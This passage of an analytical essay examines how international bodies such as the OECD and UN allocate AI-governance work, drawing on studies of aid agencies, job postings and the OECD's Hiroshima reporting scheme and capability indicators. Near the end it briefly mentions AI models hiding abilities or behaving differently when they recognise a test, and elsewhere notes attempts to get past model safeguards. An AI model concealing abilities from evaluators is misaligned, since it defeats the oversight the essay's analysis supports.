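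| Coping | No | No | Schools, police, diplomacy | Most alignment research |

Placing AI work in the last column is an inference. Wilson's example of the armed forces shows how one organisation can change type. In peacetime, a general can watch every drill but can't tell whether the drills would win a war. In wartime, the general can no longer observe what soldiers are doing, but everybody eventually learns who won. Testing a model before release resembles the peacetime army, because anyone with access can inspect the instructions, transcripts and scores, but nobody yet knows whether the model will behave well among millions of users.

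Standards are harder to classify because some have outcomes that are much easier to observe than others. A mobile phone standard is easy to check, since two phones either connect or they don't. A committee that writes a standard for managing AI risk has no such test. It can count its meetings, its drafts and eventually the companies that adopt the text, and still not know whether those companies' systems became safer.

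Summits also combine work that is easy to measure with work that is hard to measure. Wilson classed diplomatic services as coping agencies because superiors cannot listen to most of their diplomats' conversations or be sure what came of them. A summit gives this diplomacy a date, a guest list and a signed declaration, which are easy to record, but it is much harder to establish whether governments behave differently afterwards.

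Searching for a way past a model's safeguards is closer to craft. A manager may not be able to tell by watching an expert whether they are making progress, but can easily see when an attack succeeds. In alignment research, both progress and results are usually hard to see. A researcher at a whiteboard may be close to an important idea or completely stuck, and the outcome that matters, whether much stronger systems do what people intend, may be years away. One exception is a theorem about how a small system behaves, because others can check the proof even if they don't know how the researcher arrived at it.

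Wilson thought that work with measurable outcomes tends to drive out work without them, and compared this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives good money out of circulation. His sorting of agencies into types is only a guide, though. Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, treats Wilson as a leading example of scholars who group agencies and then deduce each group's incentives. If an agency is put in the wrong group, the incentives deduced for it will be wrong too. The grouping also depends on what the funder accepts as an outcome. A minister who regards a published test report as the goal will see a testing institute as a production agency, like a tax office, and will ask for more reports.

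### Evidence from foreign aid

Nobody has measured whether AI bodies behave as the model predicts, but the public management scholar Dan Honig has studied a similar problem in foreign aid. Aid agencies answer to legislatures or to boards of member governments. Their work ranges from roads, which are easy to inspect, to justice systems, whose quality is hard to judge.

Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, compiled success ratings for more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies completed in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013, converting the ratings to a six-point scale where necessary. Honig also scored each agency's autonomy, using international surveys of how the agencies gave aid. The score combined an agency's political security with its willingness to give up control.

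Every agency's ratings were lower in unstable countries, but some fell much further. The predicted drop from a fairly stable country such as Armenia to a much less stable one such as Nigeria was more than half a point for the least autonomous agency and about 0.06 points for the most autonomous. Honig's explanation is that agencies afraid of their funders need numbers to show them. Managers therefore set targets, and field staff can't act on things they notice but can't prove, such as signs that a friendly minister is about to lose his job.

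Honig compares each agency's projects only with that agency's other projects, so an agency that rates itself generously everywhere doesn't distort the result. An agency that is more generous in unstable countries could distort it, although the result held when Honig accounted for who did the rating. The method also can't show which agency did best overall.

A bigger weakness is that the sample has only nine agencies. An earlier working paper, *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2014), analyses each one separately, and the link between autonomy and performance in fragile countries is loose. The European Commission had the lowest autonomy score of the nine, but its performance fell less in fragile countries than that of five other agencies. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) had the highest score, and its performance hardly fell at all. One unusual agency may account for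 much of the overall result.

The working paper also divides projects by task, which bears more directly on measurability. Autonomy made no difference for roads, power lines and other work that outsiders can easily inspect, but it did for management and policy work in related fields. Some of those samples were small, with 39 projects in transport management, 55 in agricultural policy and 160 in social services, and the estimated effect shrank as the samples grew. The effect was 0.19 for all 1,530 administrative and policy projects, slightly less than the 0.23 for projects of every kind. The case that autonomy matters more for hard-to-measure work therefore depends mostly on the lack of an effect for roads and power lines.

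Those results concern the success of projects, not how staff divided their effort, so they test Holmstrom and Milgrom's model only indirectly. A case from South Africa tests it more directly. In the mid-2000s DFID and USAID, the American aid agency, both wanted to help municipalities there run themselves better. USAID considered placing advisers in town halls but initially decided against it, partly because it would have struggled to measure their work consistently. It ran training sessions instead, and counted the sessions and the people who came. One person involved called this counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on.

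DFID's results were mixed, but Honig judged them substantially better than USAID's. The official records give the opposite impression. *Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig 2020) points out that USAID counted its project as a success because it delivered all the training, while DFID's evaluation admitted that some municipalities had little to show for the money. Honig's 35 interviews on the two projects found no South African beneficiary who could remember USAID's. The USAID project was the second phase of a programme that had already used a very similar approach. Because USAID judged success by the training delivered, the people who might have learned from the failure did not see it.

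This was one of four pairs of projects that Honig compared, all from Liberia and South Africa. Relying on field staff's judgement worked better in three. In the fourth, which had the most verifiable task and the most stable setting, tight targets did better. Four pairs are too few to settle much, and Honig chose them to explore a theory, but the exception is what the theory predicts. Control also has benefits, because field staff can be mistaken or prejudiced, or can grow too close to the people they work with.

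Aid agencies know about the problem. In an OECD survey that Honig cites, 24 of 27 agencies often or always had trouble using information on results for accountability. Researchers who evaluate aid have also mostly studied what is easiest to check. According to a passage from Honig's book quoted in *Thought Provokers*, 64.9 percent of rigorous evaluations between 2000 and 2012 dealt with health and only 3.3 percent with public-sector management. Management reforms are probably studied less because it is hard to tell what would have happened without them, or to find an outcome that outsiders can verify.

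AI testing shares features with the cases where Honig found targets harmful. Models change every few months, and an experienced evaluator may notice something odd in a transcript long before anyone can turn it into a score. An evaluator who has to complete a fixed list of tests may not be free to follow it up. But more freedom isn't obviously safer, because institutes depend on companies for access, and evaluators who work closely with a company may come to share its views. Honig also suggests people with more autonomy may be better motivated. If so, tight targets do harm in two ways in the model above, by raising *a*₁ and lowering *m*.

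### Two questions to ask of any AI activity

Applying any of this to an AI body requires sorting its activities by how visible the work is (whether the funder can see a result within a budget cycle) and how difficult it is (whether an accepted method exists for doing it). Putting tests and summits in one group and alignment in the other would confuse the two.

| | Accepted method | No accepted method |
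|---|---|---|
| **Result within a budget cycle** | Running an established test on a new model; compiling a database of AI policies; holding a summit | Testing whether a model is incapable of a dangerous task; estimating how much a model helps a novice with a weapon |
| **No result within a budget cycle** | Recording AI incidents for many years; tracking whether companies keep to a standard | Showing that test results predict behaviour in use; finding alignment techniques that hold for much stronger systems |

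IGC's *Choices, choices*, a review of Honig's book, quotes Honig's definition of a verifiable project as one where the best available number is tightly linked to the project's goal. In South Africa, the number of people trained was accurate but had little to do with how well the municipalities worked. A funder may see such a number every year without seeing a result. For an AI safety institute, the number of flaws developers fixed is somewhat better evidence of results than the number of models tested, which shows only that the institute was busy.

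A capability test can be both visible and difficult. A model that breaks into a test network once under fair conditions has shown that it can, but if it fails 200 times, the institute still has the hard problem of working out whether an untried set-up would have let it succeed. Either way, the institute publishes one report and adds one test to its total. A rising number of tests therefore doesn't show whether the institute is doing serious work on hard problems.

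Funders can also change how an activity rates on the first question without changing the work. A grant programme, such as the UK institute's alignment grants, gives ministers something to announce this year, even though the research may take ten years. That may protect the research, but it may also lead ministers to count the grants and lose interest in what the researchers find.

Keeping records of AI incidents for ten years, in the bottom left of the table, requires patience more than scientific insight, and it would help researchers find out whether test results predict real behaviour. If AI bodies neglect alignment research, they can reasonably reply that nobody knows how to do it, but that reason doesn't apply to record-keeping. If they neglect work because it is difficult, we would expect them to neglect the right-hand column but still do the work in the left. If they are chasing visible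 results instead, the whole bottom row would be neglected, including the easy work.

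## How hiring follows the priorities of powerful states

Few international organisations publish how they divide their staff among subjects, but they do advertise jobs. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) used 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024 to track which subjects each one was hiring for and when those changed. Liu concludes that senior staff take up new subjects on their own initiative, but only when the organisation's most powerful member state cares about those subjects.

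Job postings can reveal shifts in an organization's work that its formal mandate does not show. Education is still at the core of UNESCO's mandate, but its share of the work described in UNESCO's job postings has fallen. Human resources officers told Liu that postings must be accurate to attract the right applicants, and that internal rules hold staff to the duties listed. Department heads write most of the postings. Member states approve budgets and the number of posts but give little attention to what each job involves, so the postings mostly reflect managers' choices.

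Liu labelled 3,106 postings by hand, then used them to train a language model, RoBERTa, to label the rest. The 27 categories were 25 policy areas, AI, and administrative support. In a test on postings held back from training, everything the model labelled as AI was about AI, but it missed 27 percent of the AI jobs. Liu then divided each job equally among its subjects, so a job covering agriculture, development and trade counted as a third of a job in each, and averaged the results for each organisation.

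These organisations' total staff grows by only about 3 percent a year, which suggests that a large rise in one subject's share comes at least partly from moving effort away from other work. A senior officer at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told Liu that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" and that the fund had stopped hiring traditional macroeconomists.

The data can't show whether AI bodies prefer visible work to hard problems, because a job writing an AI toolkit and a job studying whether safety tests predict anything would both count as AI jobs.

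### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI urgent for many governments, but not all of them wanted international organisations to deal with it. Liu treats each organisation's largest member economy as its most powerful principal. Liu counts a state as paying more attention to AI if it mentioned AI more in its UN General Assembly speeches after the release, with three exceptions made by judgement. Organisations whose work is far removed from AI serve as a comparison group.

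| Group | Number of bodies | Examples | Change in focus on telecommunications and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member economy raised its attention to AI | 48 | European Investment Bank, European Banking Authority | Up about 23.7 percentage points |
| Largest member economy did not | 73 | World Bank, OECD, UNESCO, ITU | No significant rise |
| Comparison group | 24 | UNAIDS, Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources | Used as the baseline |

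Comparing an organisation's postings before and after the release wouldn't be enough, because all organisations may have been hiring more technology staff anyway. Liu therefore uses a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose that focus on a subject rose from 5 to 12 percent in one group and from 2 to 3 percent in the comparison group. The estimated effect would be 7 − 1 = 6 percentage points. The equation makes the same subtraction across many organisations and quarters:

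$$Y_{it} = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{Treated}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \gamma_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

*Y* is the share of organisation *i*'s advertised work that concerned the subject in quarter *t*. "Treated" is 1 for the group of interest and 0 for the comparison group, and "Post" is 1 after the release and 0 before it. Their product is 1 only for the group of interest after the release, and *β* is the estimated effect. The term *γ* is each organisation's own usual level, and *δ* accounts for anything that affected all of them in the same quarter. The constant *α* sets the overall level, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder.

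The method works only if the groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Liu looked for differences between them in the four quarters before the release and found none that were statistically significant. But the estimates are so imprecise that Liu's chart of them needs a scale from −1 to 1, the full range of possible changes in a share, so the groups could have been drifting apart without the check detecting it.

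Where the member with the largest economy had increased its attention to AI, the rise was bigger if its economy was much larger than those of the next few members. The size of its economy relative to the whole membership made little difference.

### Climate work and the 2016 election

Liu applied the same method to climate change around September 2015, when governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement. In 43 organisations whose largest member economy was paying more attention to climate, climate's share of advertised work rose by about 14 percentage points within a year, according to a conference version of the paper. Most of these organisations' climate jobs were mid-level or senior posts on medium or long contracts, so the hiring was more than a show of interest. The comparison group showed no significant rise, but it had only four members, including a cancer research agency and a commission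 on missing persons, and a few unusual postings at any of them could have affected the estimate.

Liu used Donald Trump's election in November 2016 to test whether organisations also drop a subject when their principal loses interest in it. Climate change was as serious a problem as before, but Trump had campaigned for more fossil fuels. Over the next year, climate focus fell by about 26 percentage points in 11 US-led development bodies, compared with organisations led by other states. Among all 38 US-led organisations, the fall was 8.6 points and not statistically significant. The evidence that organisations drop a subject therefore comes mostly from development bodies, which had been especially active in taking up climate work.

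The Asian Development Bank doesn't fit this account well. Liu uses it as a leading example of expansion into climate work and attributes much of that work to Japan's influence. But the bank's largest member economy is the United States, so the election test includes it among the bodies that should have retreated. GDP is a poor measure of who runs the bank, whose presidents have all been Japanese.

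### Whether the money came first

States can also steer an organisation through earmarked funding, voluntary contributions that a donor restricts to a named project or theme. If this funding drove the expansion, climate money should rise before climate hiring does. Liu matched the job postings to 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, leaving 90 organisations, and tested whether a rise in an organisation's climate money predicted more climate work the following year. The test covers only climate because most earmarked money goes to development-related organisations.

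None of the four measures of climate money predicted a significant increase in climate work, and one predicted a decrease. Measuring the work two or three years later instead of one did not change this result. If climate's share of the money donors promised rose from 0 to 100 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in climate focus the next year would range only from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 6. Liu infers that organisations usually began the new work within their existing budgets.

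The organisations may still have been chasing funds. A secretariat that takes up climate work in the hope of attracting donors will hire first and receive the money later, if at all. Detecting this would require testing whether hiring predicts later funding, which Liu leaves to future work. Liu's test also covers only earmarked money, so it would not detect a director's attempt to protect the organisation's regular budget. A donor might also hint at funding long before promising any. The results count against the idea that donors paid in advance for expansion into climate work, but they don't show whether AI work at UNESCO or the ITU followed the same pattern.

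### What senior staff want

Between May and September 2025, Liu interviewed 14 people with experience of 11 organisations, half of whom had held senior or leadership positions. They said that new directions often start near the top, especially in offices responsible for leadership, strategy, fundraising and external relations. The involvement of fundraisers is another reason not to rule out money as a motive.

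Most of the motives Liu's interviewees described were broader than money. The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble, and two former senior officials told Liu that when there is no crisis, its leaders "need to look for other things to do". The leaders push into climate and health because they "always need to be relevant". At the International Labour Organization (ILO), one senior leader was enthusiastic about climate because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". These motives seem closer to Carpenter's theory of reputation than to Niskanen's theory of budgets, although an organisation that stays relevant is also more likely to keep its budget.

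Powerful members influence which ideas international bodies pursue. Junior staff at the World Bank have some freedom to explore their interests, but managers filter their proposals according to what the main shareholders want and then lobby for support. At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many member states wanted more lending to private businesses, but Canada wasn't interested, and getting the subject on the agenda was very hard. The bank did more work on gender, which Canada favoured. China also belongs to the bank and has a far larger economy than Canada, so choosing the principal by GDP would again give the wrong answer.

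Staff sometimes take on more work than member governments want. The United States repeatedly warned the ILO against climate work unrelated to labour, and it resisted when the IMF's leaders sought a role in vaccines. In 2023, a Treasury official in the Biden administration, which supported international cooperation on climate, said the IMF "should not be experts on climate issues". A government can care about a problem without wanting a particular body to work on it, and a count of words in UN speeches measures only how much the government cares.

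The interviews make Liu's explanation more plausible, but some accounts of leaders' motives come from people who worked under them. None of the 14 interviewees is listed as having worked at the OECD, UNESCO or the ITU, and the examples Liu reports from the interviews concern climate, health, gender and lending rather than AI.

### Doubts about the AI result

The rise of 23.7 percentage points is for AI and telecommunications work combined, with telecommunications including internet and postal services. Liu combined them because there were too few AI jobs to analyse separately, and because governments might respond to AI with broader telecommunications rules. AI accounted for well under 1 percent of advertised work across all the organisations, even after ChatGPT's release, so most of the rise was probably in other digital work.

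Nearly all of the 48 organisations in the group that expanded are European, and 33 are EU institutions or agencies, so anything else that led EU bodies to hire more digital staff from late 2022 would look like a response to ChatGPT. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, for example, the EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which gave the European Banking Authority and two sister agencies new duties to oversee technology firms that banks and insurers depend on. The banking authority is one of the three organisations Liu names as examples of expansion.

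Removing the European Commission, which has its own AI Office, didn't change Liu's result. Many EU agencies are offshoots of a larger organisation, so Liu also looked at offshoots whose largest economy hadn't raised its attention to AI, and found no significant rise. Neither check rules out a cause that affected EU agencies in general but not the offshoots of other organisations.

Germany is also the largest member economy in all 33 EU bodies. Liu's margins of error account for similarities between quarters within the same organisation, but not for the effect of Germany's speeches on how dozens of organisations are classified. The comparison is closer to a test of a few governments than of 48 independent organisations, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published margins of error.

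Without a comparison group, Liu estimated the jump at 27.8 percentage points over the first three quarters, 21.4 over the whole period and 10.7 with the first quarter left out. None of these estimates is twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Liu's theory has also changed during the project. Liu (2025) used 674,700 postings from 238 organisations and expected the most expansion where powerful members agreed on policy and the organisation had resources it could easily redirect. The current version puts most weight on a single leading state. Researchers often revise a theory as they learn from their data, but the same data then provide a weaker test of the revised theory. The AI result is fairly good evidence that many European bodies moved towards digital work after 2022, but weaker evidence that they did so to please a powerful government.

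### The OECD, UNESCO and the ITU

The United States, China and Indonesia are the three exceptions to Liu's rule about speeches. They mentioned AI at the General Assembly, but Liu classified them as not prioritising international AI governance. Liu's reasons are that the United States preferred decentralised regulation and voluntary standards, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly concerned with redistribution to developing countries.

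These judgements greatly affect the result, because most of the 73 organisations in the group that didn't expand have one of those three states as their largest economy. If Liu had applied the rule about speeches without exceptions, many of them would have been in the group that was supposed to expand, and that group's average rise would probably have been much smaller. Liu's view of the United States is defensible for 2022 and 2023, but in March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI.

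The OECD, UNESCO and the ITU are in the group of 73, so Liu's theory predicts that they would not expand into AI. All three have taken on AI work. This doesn't refute the theory, partly because two of them started too early for the test. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In a chart in the conference version, Liu labels both as working on AI before and after ChatGPT. A comparison that begins in November 2022 can't explain why they took up the subject, and they had less room for a sudden increase than a body starting from nothing.

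The ITU shouldn't really be in this comparison. Liu says the analysis covers organisations whose mandates do not centre on AI or telecommunications, but telecommunications is the ITU's main job. If it moved an engineer from mobile networks to AI standards, the combined measure wouldn't change.

The data also include few postings from the OECD and the ITU. Neither is among the 30 organisations with the most postings, and the thirtieth, the African Union, had 1,114. The OECD and the ITU therefore each averaged at most about 16 a quarter, too few to track a subject as rare as AI. UNESCO had 7,110, or about 100 a quarter. Liu doesn't report separate AI estimates for any of the three, and an average across 73 organisations could easily hide growth in a few of them.

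The theory may be too simple for these bodies. Liu accepts that an organisation can have several powerful principals but considers one at a time for simplicity. A group of rich members could support AI work at the OECD even if the largest member was unenthusiastic. The United States might welcome AI work at the OECD, where most members are its allies, but oppose the same work at a UN agency.

UNESCO is the most difficult case for Liu's coding. The United States did not rejoin until 2023, so China was UNESCO's largest member economy when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Liu classified China as giving low priority to international AI governance because it wanted that governance to go through the UN, but this seems a reason to expect China to support a UN agency's work on AI. The 2025 version of the paper reported that UNESCO widened its scope after the United States left and China gained control, and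 Liu is now studying how organisations seek new principals after a major state withdraws. If UNESCO's staff were seeking a new principal, they had a good reason to take up AI, and Liu's theory would explain UNESCO's expansion better than the coding does.

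## How the OECD came to own AI policy measurement, and who competes with it

The OECD may have taken up AI so early partly because governments already thought of it when they wanted to compare national policies. This is an example of issue ownership, an idea political scientists developed to explain elections.

### From political parties to organisations

Petrocik (1996) proposed in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* that candidates campaign on the problems voters already trust their party to handle. The evidence came from news coverage of American presidential elections between 1960 and 1992 and from voters' lists of the country's most important problems. Candidates did stress different issues, and election results followed voters' concerns. A party can therefore gain when the public starts worrying about one of its issues, even if nobody's opinion of the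 party changes.

According to *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch, 2012), this definition mixes thinking of a party as soon as an issue comes up with believing that the party would handle the issue best. In an online survey of Flemish voters, 95 percent associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59 percent gave them the top score, alone or jointly, for handling it. The sample wasn't representative, but the gap is large, and the two measures were almost uncorrelated across all the issues in the survey.

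The same gap could exist for an international organisation. A finance ministry might use the OECD's figures on AI investment without believing that the OECD could test a model for dangerous abilities.

The theory needs some changes to apply to organisations. The audience is a few dozen governments, plus companies and other international bodies, and because it never votes, its opinion has to be inferred from what it does. Unlike a party, which can campaign on any issue it likes, a secretariat needs its principals' permission and money. Governments can also give the same job to two organisations, while a voter usually has to choose one party. The importance of framing carries over best. The OECD gains when governments worry about AI, but it gains more when they see AI as a matter of growth, jobs and comparable statistics.

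An organisation seems to own an issue when other bodies defer to it, lawmakers copy its definitions, and states ask it to run secretariats. There is some evidence of each for the OECD. In 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, committed to AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both use nearly the same words as the OECD to define an AI system, which it describes as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD also hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group founded in 2020, and the G7 later asked it to monitor a code of conduct for AI developers.

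None of this shows that governments trust the OECD with technical safety work. Lawmakers may copy a definition simply because companies would rather not deal with several. International bodies also don't always defer to the OECD. When more than 40 UN bodies wrote a joint paper on AI governance in 2024, they took their description of an AI system's life cycle from UNESCO.

### How the OECD entered health policy

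The OECD has expanded like this before, into health policy. Its founding treaty tasked it with promoting economic growth, but it now publishes widely on hospitals, mental health and antibiotic resistance. *Mandate Expansion into and within a New Domain* (2024) traces the change through 548 publications from 1961 to September 2022, using a topic model (software that groups documents by the words they share) and a close reading of selected texts.

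The study divides mandate expansion into entering a field and then moving towards its centre. An organisation enters by running projects, publishing reports and joining existing networks. It has fully entered once member states formally give it the work, for instance by approving a new unit with a budget. Not all organisations try to reach the centre, which means setting aims for the field and leading a broad range of other bodies in pursuing them.

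The study takes three strategies for doing this from the political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet:

- *Naturalisation* means presenting a new subject as part of the old mandate. In the early 1970s, after an internal debate about what growth was for, the OECD chose eight measures of wellbeing for use in economic planning, and health was one of them.
- *Expertisation* means building up data and skills that others need. The OECD compared health spending in rich countries at a time when the World Health Organization (WHO) concentrated on poorer ones.
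- *Technicalisation* means acting as a neutral manager or go-between, as the OECD's nuclear agency did in the 1980s when it helped countries exchange information about incidents at power plants.

For about thirty years this produced reports but no settled mandate. Then the WHO published its *World Health Report 2000*, whose measurements angered several OECD governments. The United States and Australia were especially unhappy and wanted another body to compare health systems. The OECD had the data, and its secretary-general, Don Johnston, was keen to take on the work. Johnston's central fund and voluntary contributions from member states paid for a three-year project that began in 2001. The OECD created a Health Division in 2004 and began funding some of the work from its regular budget in 2005. About four-fifths of the publications in the sample appeared after 2004.

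The study concludes that the OECD is still not central to global health. Its main partners are the European Commission and the G20, and it has little experience of leading large projects that involve poorer countries, charities or private partnerships.

Public documents show what the OECD published but not what its staff intended, so "strategy" may overstate how much they planned. The categories are also so broad that almost any report with statistics would count as expertisation. The order of events is more informative. The secretariat had spent decades collecting data that no government considered essential, and the data became valuable when a rival upset powerful members, so both persistence and luck seem to have mattered.

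### The same steps in AI

The OECD got its formal mandate for AI much faster. It held a forum on AI in 2016, and by May 2019 its members had adopted the AI principles as a formal recommendation. In it, they also called for internationally comparable measures of AI and instructed an OECD committee to develop them and to monitor how governments applied the principles. By the health study's test, the OECD had fully entered the field within about three years. Naturalisation was easy because few people needed persuading that AI was relevant to economic growth.

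The next year the OECD opened a policy observatory, a public website with a database of national AI policies and figures on areas such as investment and research. The site now includes an index of how far countries have put the principles into practice. The OECD wrote the standard and also measures who meets it. This makes it hard for another organisation to compete, because it would have to collect the same information again or persuade governments to report twice.

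GPAI might have become such a rival. It began with 15 members and was meant to support practical work on responsible AI, but Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) found in *Global AI governance* that it had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful governance measures. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work and kept the GPAI name. The combined group had 44 members, including India and Brazil, which don't belong to the OECD.

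The OECD also runs an incident monitor, launched in 2023, which uses software to find news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Its counts partly reflect how interested journalists are, and they miss failures that companies don't disclose. But the monitor's live website makes it more visible than most long-term record-keeping, which may help protect it.

The table separates what states asked for from what the secretariat supplied.

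| Activity | States' part | Secretariat's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles, 2019 | Adopted them as a formal recommendation | Convened the experts who prepared the proposals |
| Policy observatory, 2020 | Asked for comparable measures and a place to exchange information | Built the website and database |
| Incident monitor, 2023 | Made no specific request in the 2019 recommendation | Built and runs it, with outside experts |
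| GPAI merger, 2024 | Agreed to combine the two memberships | Had hosted GPAI's secretariat since 2020 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | G7 asked for a way to monitor its code and oversaw the drafting | Presented the first draft, ran the pilot, publishes the reports |
| Capability indicators, 2025 | Had made a general call for measures of AI | Developed the scales over five years |

States seem to have been most specific about what they wanted from the Hiroshima framework, while the secretariat had the most freedom with the incident monitor and the capability indicators. It is hard to separate state requests from staff initiatives completely, because international officials often help write the requests they later receive. Member states also approve the OECD's programme of work, so even ideas from the staff need their consent.

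The capability indicators are the project most likely to have started as a secretariat initiative. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* cites the EU's AI Act, the 2025 Paris AI summit and the OECD's own recommendation as evidence that governments need them. But the project began around 2019, well before the Act became law or the summit was held.

### What the Hiroshima reports contain

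In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named after that year's summit in Hiroshima. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks and labelling AI-generated content. The following March, G7 ministers called on the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), a G7 working group oversaw the drafting of a reporting framework, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested the draft that summer.

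Companies filed 25 reports in 2025. The OECD then simplified the questions and launched version 2.0 in May 2026, announcing that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). Between June and September, 31 reports arrived, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. That is a respectable increase for a voluntary scheme, but the total is a poor measure of how much of the AI industry the scheme covers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI all pledged, but each would add only one report to the total, the same as a preparatory school that also pledged.

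Participation in the scheme has depended partly on which government was promoting it. Of the first 24 reports, nine came from Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process, and seven from the United States. None came from Britain, France or Italy, which are also G7 members. When France hosted the launch of version 2.0, many of the pledges came from French firms.

The questions cover seven themes: finding and evaluating risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, publishing information about systems, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. The first version had 39 questions and no page limit, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies had to answer every question, but several marked some as "not applicable".

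According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Companies attest to the accuracy of their own reports. The OECD can remove a company from its list if someone discovers that its report was false or that it didn't act as it reported, but the rules don't require the secretariat to look for such cases. The OECD displays each participant's name and logo, while stating that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

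*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an outside review, draws on the first 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed or used the scheme. It found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Many companies didn't separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates. This was partly because some questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. Some developers under close public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed readers to documents they had already published. The reviewers, one of whom is a former American ambassador to the OECD, also thought the process useful to companies, which had to gather scattered policies and find out who was responsible for what.

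Version 2.0 combines tick-boxes with written answers, so the OECD can now count practices. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 reporting organisations build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those described specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, which includes the model and the tools and data an agent can reach. The low number is probably more informative, because companies have good reason to mention a good practice. If a company doesn't mention one, that is weak evidence that the practice is missing, although some companies may just have written short answers.

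The OECD can monitor more strictly when governments want it to. Under its anti-bribery convention, examiners from other member countries visit a government, question its officials and publish their criticisms. Examining AI companies this way would require skilled inspectors, access to confidential material and a G7 willing to offend its own firms. The present arrangement is a clear case of technicalisation. The OECD stays at the centre of the scheme by collecting participants' answers without judging them, and it would risk losing volunteers if it started to judge. It isn't clear whether the secretariat wanted this arrangement or the G7 would accept nothing more.

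### Do the capability indicators measure something hard?

The capability indicators are more ambitious. They compare AI with people in nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and handling physical objects. Each area has a five-level scale, from solved problems at level 1 to full human equivalence at level 5. More than 50 outside experts worked on the indicators. In the executive summary, the OECD calls itself "uniquely positioned to play a leading role in AI assessment", partly because of its experience in comparing human skills, such as through its well-known PISA tests of schoolchildren. In Walgrave and colleagues' terms, governments associate the OECD with AI policy, and it is asking them to regard it as competent in AI evaluation too.

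According to the methodology chapter, even AI researchers are unsure how benchmark results relate to what a system can do in real situations. The OECD gathers tests, competition results and studies of particular systems, and asks experts to fill the many gaps. Creativity and social interaction have few formal tests, and for the upper levels of the scales, experts gave estimates without solid measurements. The indicators are therefore a careful summary of existing evidence. They don't show that a test result predicts behaviour in use, and agreement among experts can't show it either.

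They also ask a different question from the one that matters most to a safety evaluator. A rating is meant to be the highest level at which AI performs reliably. If *r*ₖ is the share of level-*k* tasks that the best systems complete, and *τ* is the share that counts as reliable, the rating is roughly

$$L = \max\{\ell : r_k \ge \tau \ \text{for every } k \le \ell\}.$$

Expert judgement usually has to substitute for both *r* and *τ*. Suppose a system succeeds at a level 4 task one time in five. It gets no credit, which is sensible if an employer wants to know whether it can do a job, but one success in five is alarming if the task is breaking into a power company's network. Safety evaluators want to know the most a model might do under any set-up, whereas the indicators record what AI can be relied on to do. The indicators don't address whether a model hides an ability or behaves differently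 when it recognises a test.

Another difficulty is that ratings of AI can go out of date before they are published, even though the scales of human abilities behind them may stay useful for decades. Experts settled the ratings in November 2024, placing AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, and the report came out the following June. The report acknowledged that the ratings needed to reflect newer systems and set out plans for a first update in early 2026.

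The OECD has since applied the scales to the labour market. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a 2026 paper that compares AI's abilities with the requirements of different occupations and introduces an "AI Capability Gap Index". This work is close to the OECD's core mandate and gives ministers a number. The harder job of creating tests where none exist comes later, with a workshop planned for 2026 and the first development work for 2027. This order fits the suspicion that the OECD puts visible products first. It also has an innocent explanation, because researchers need the scales to see where tests are missing, and an organisation interested only in quick results is unlikely to have spent five years building them.

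### The UN's competing bodies

The OECD's main competitor is the United Nations, which has three relevant bodies. The oldest is an inter-agency working group on AI that the ITU and UNESCO co-lead. A General Assembly resolution created the other two in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and others. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

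These bodies compete with different parts of the OECD's work. The panel could become the authority that governments cite on what AI can do, a role the OECD wants for its capability indicators. Every government can take part in the dialogue, while GPAI is open only to its members. The working group's members have their own databases, toolkits and training programmes.

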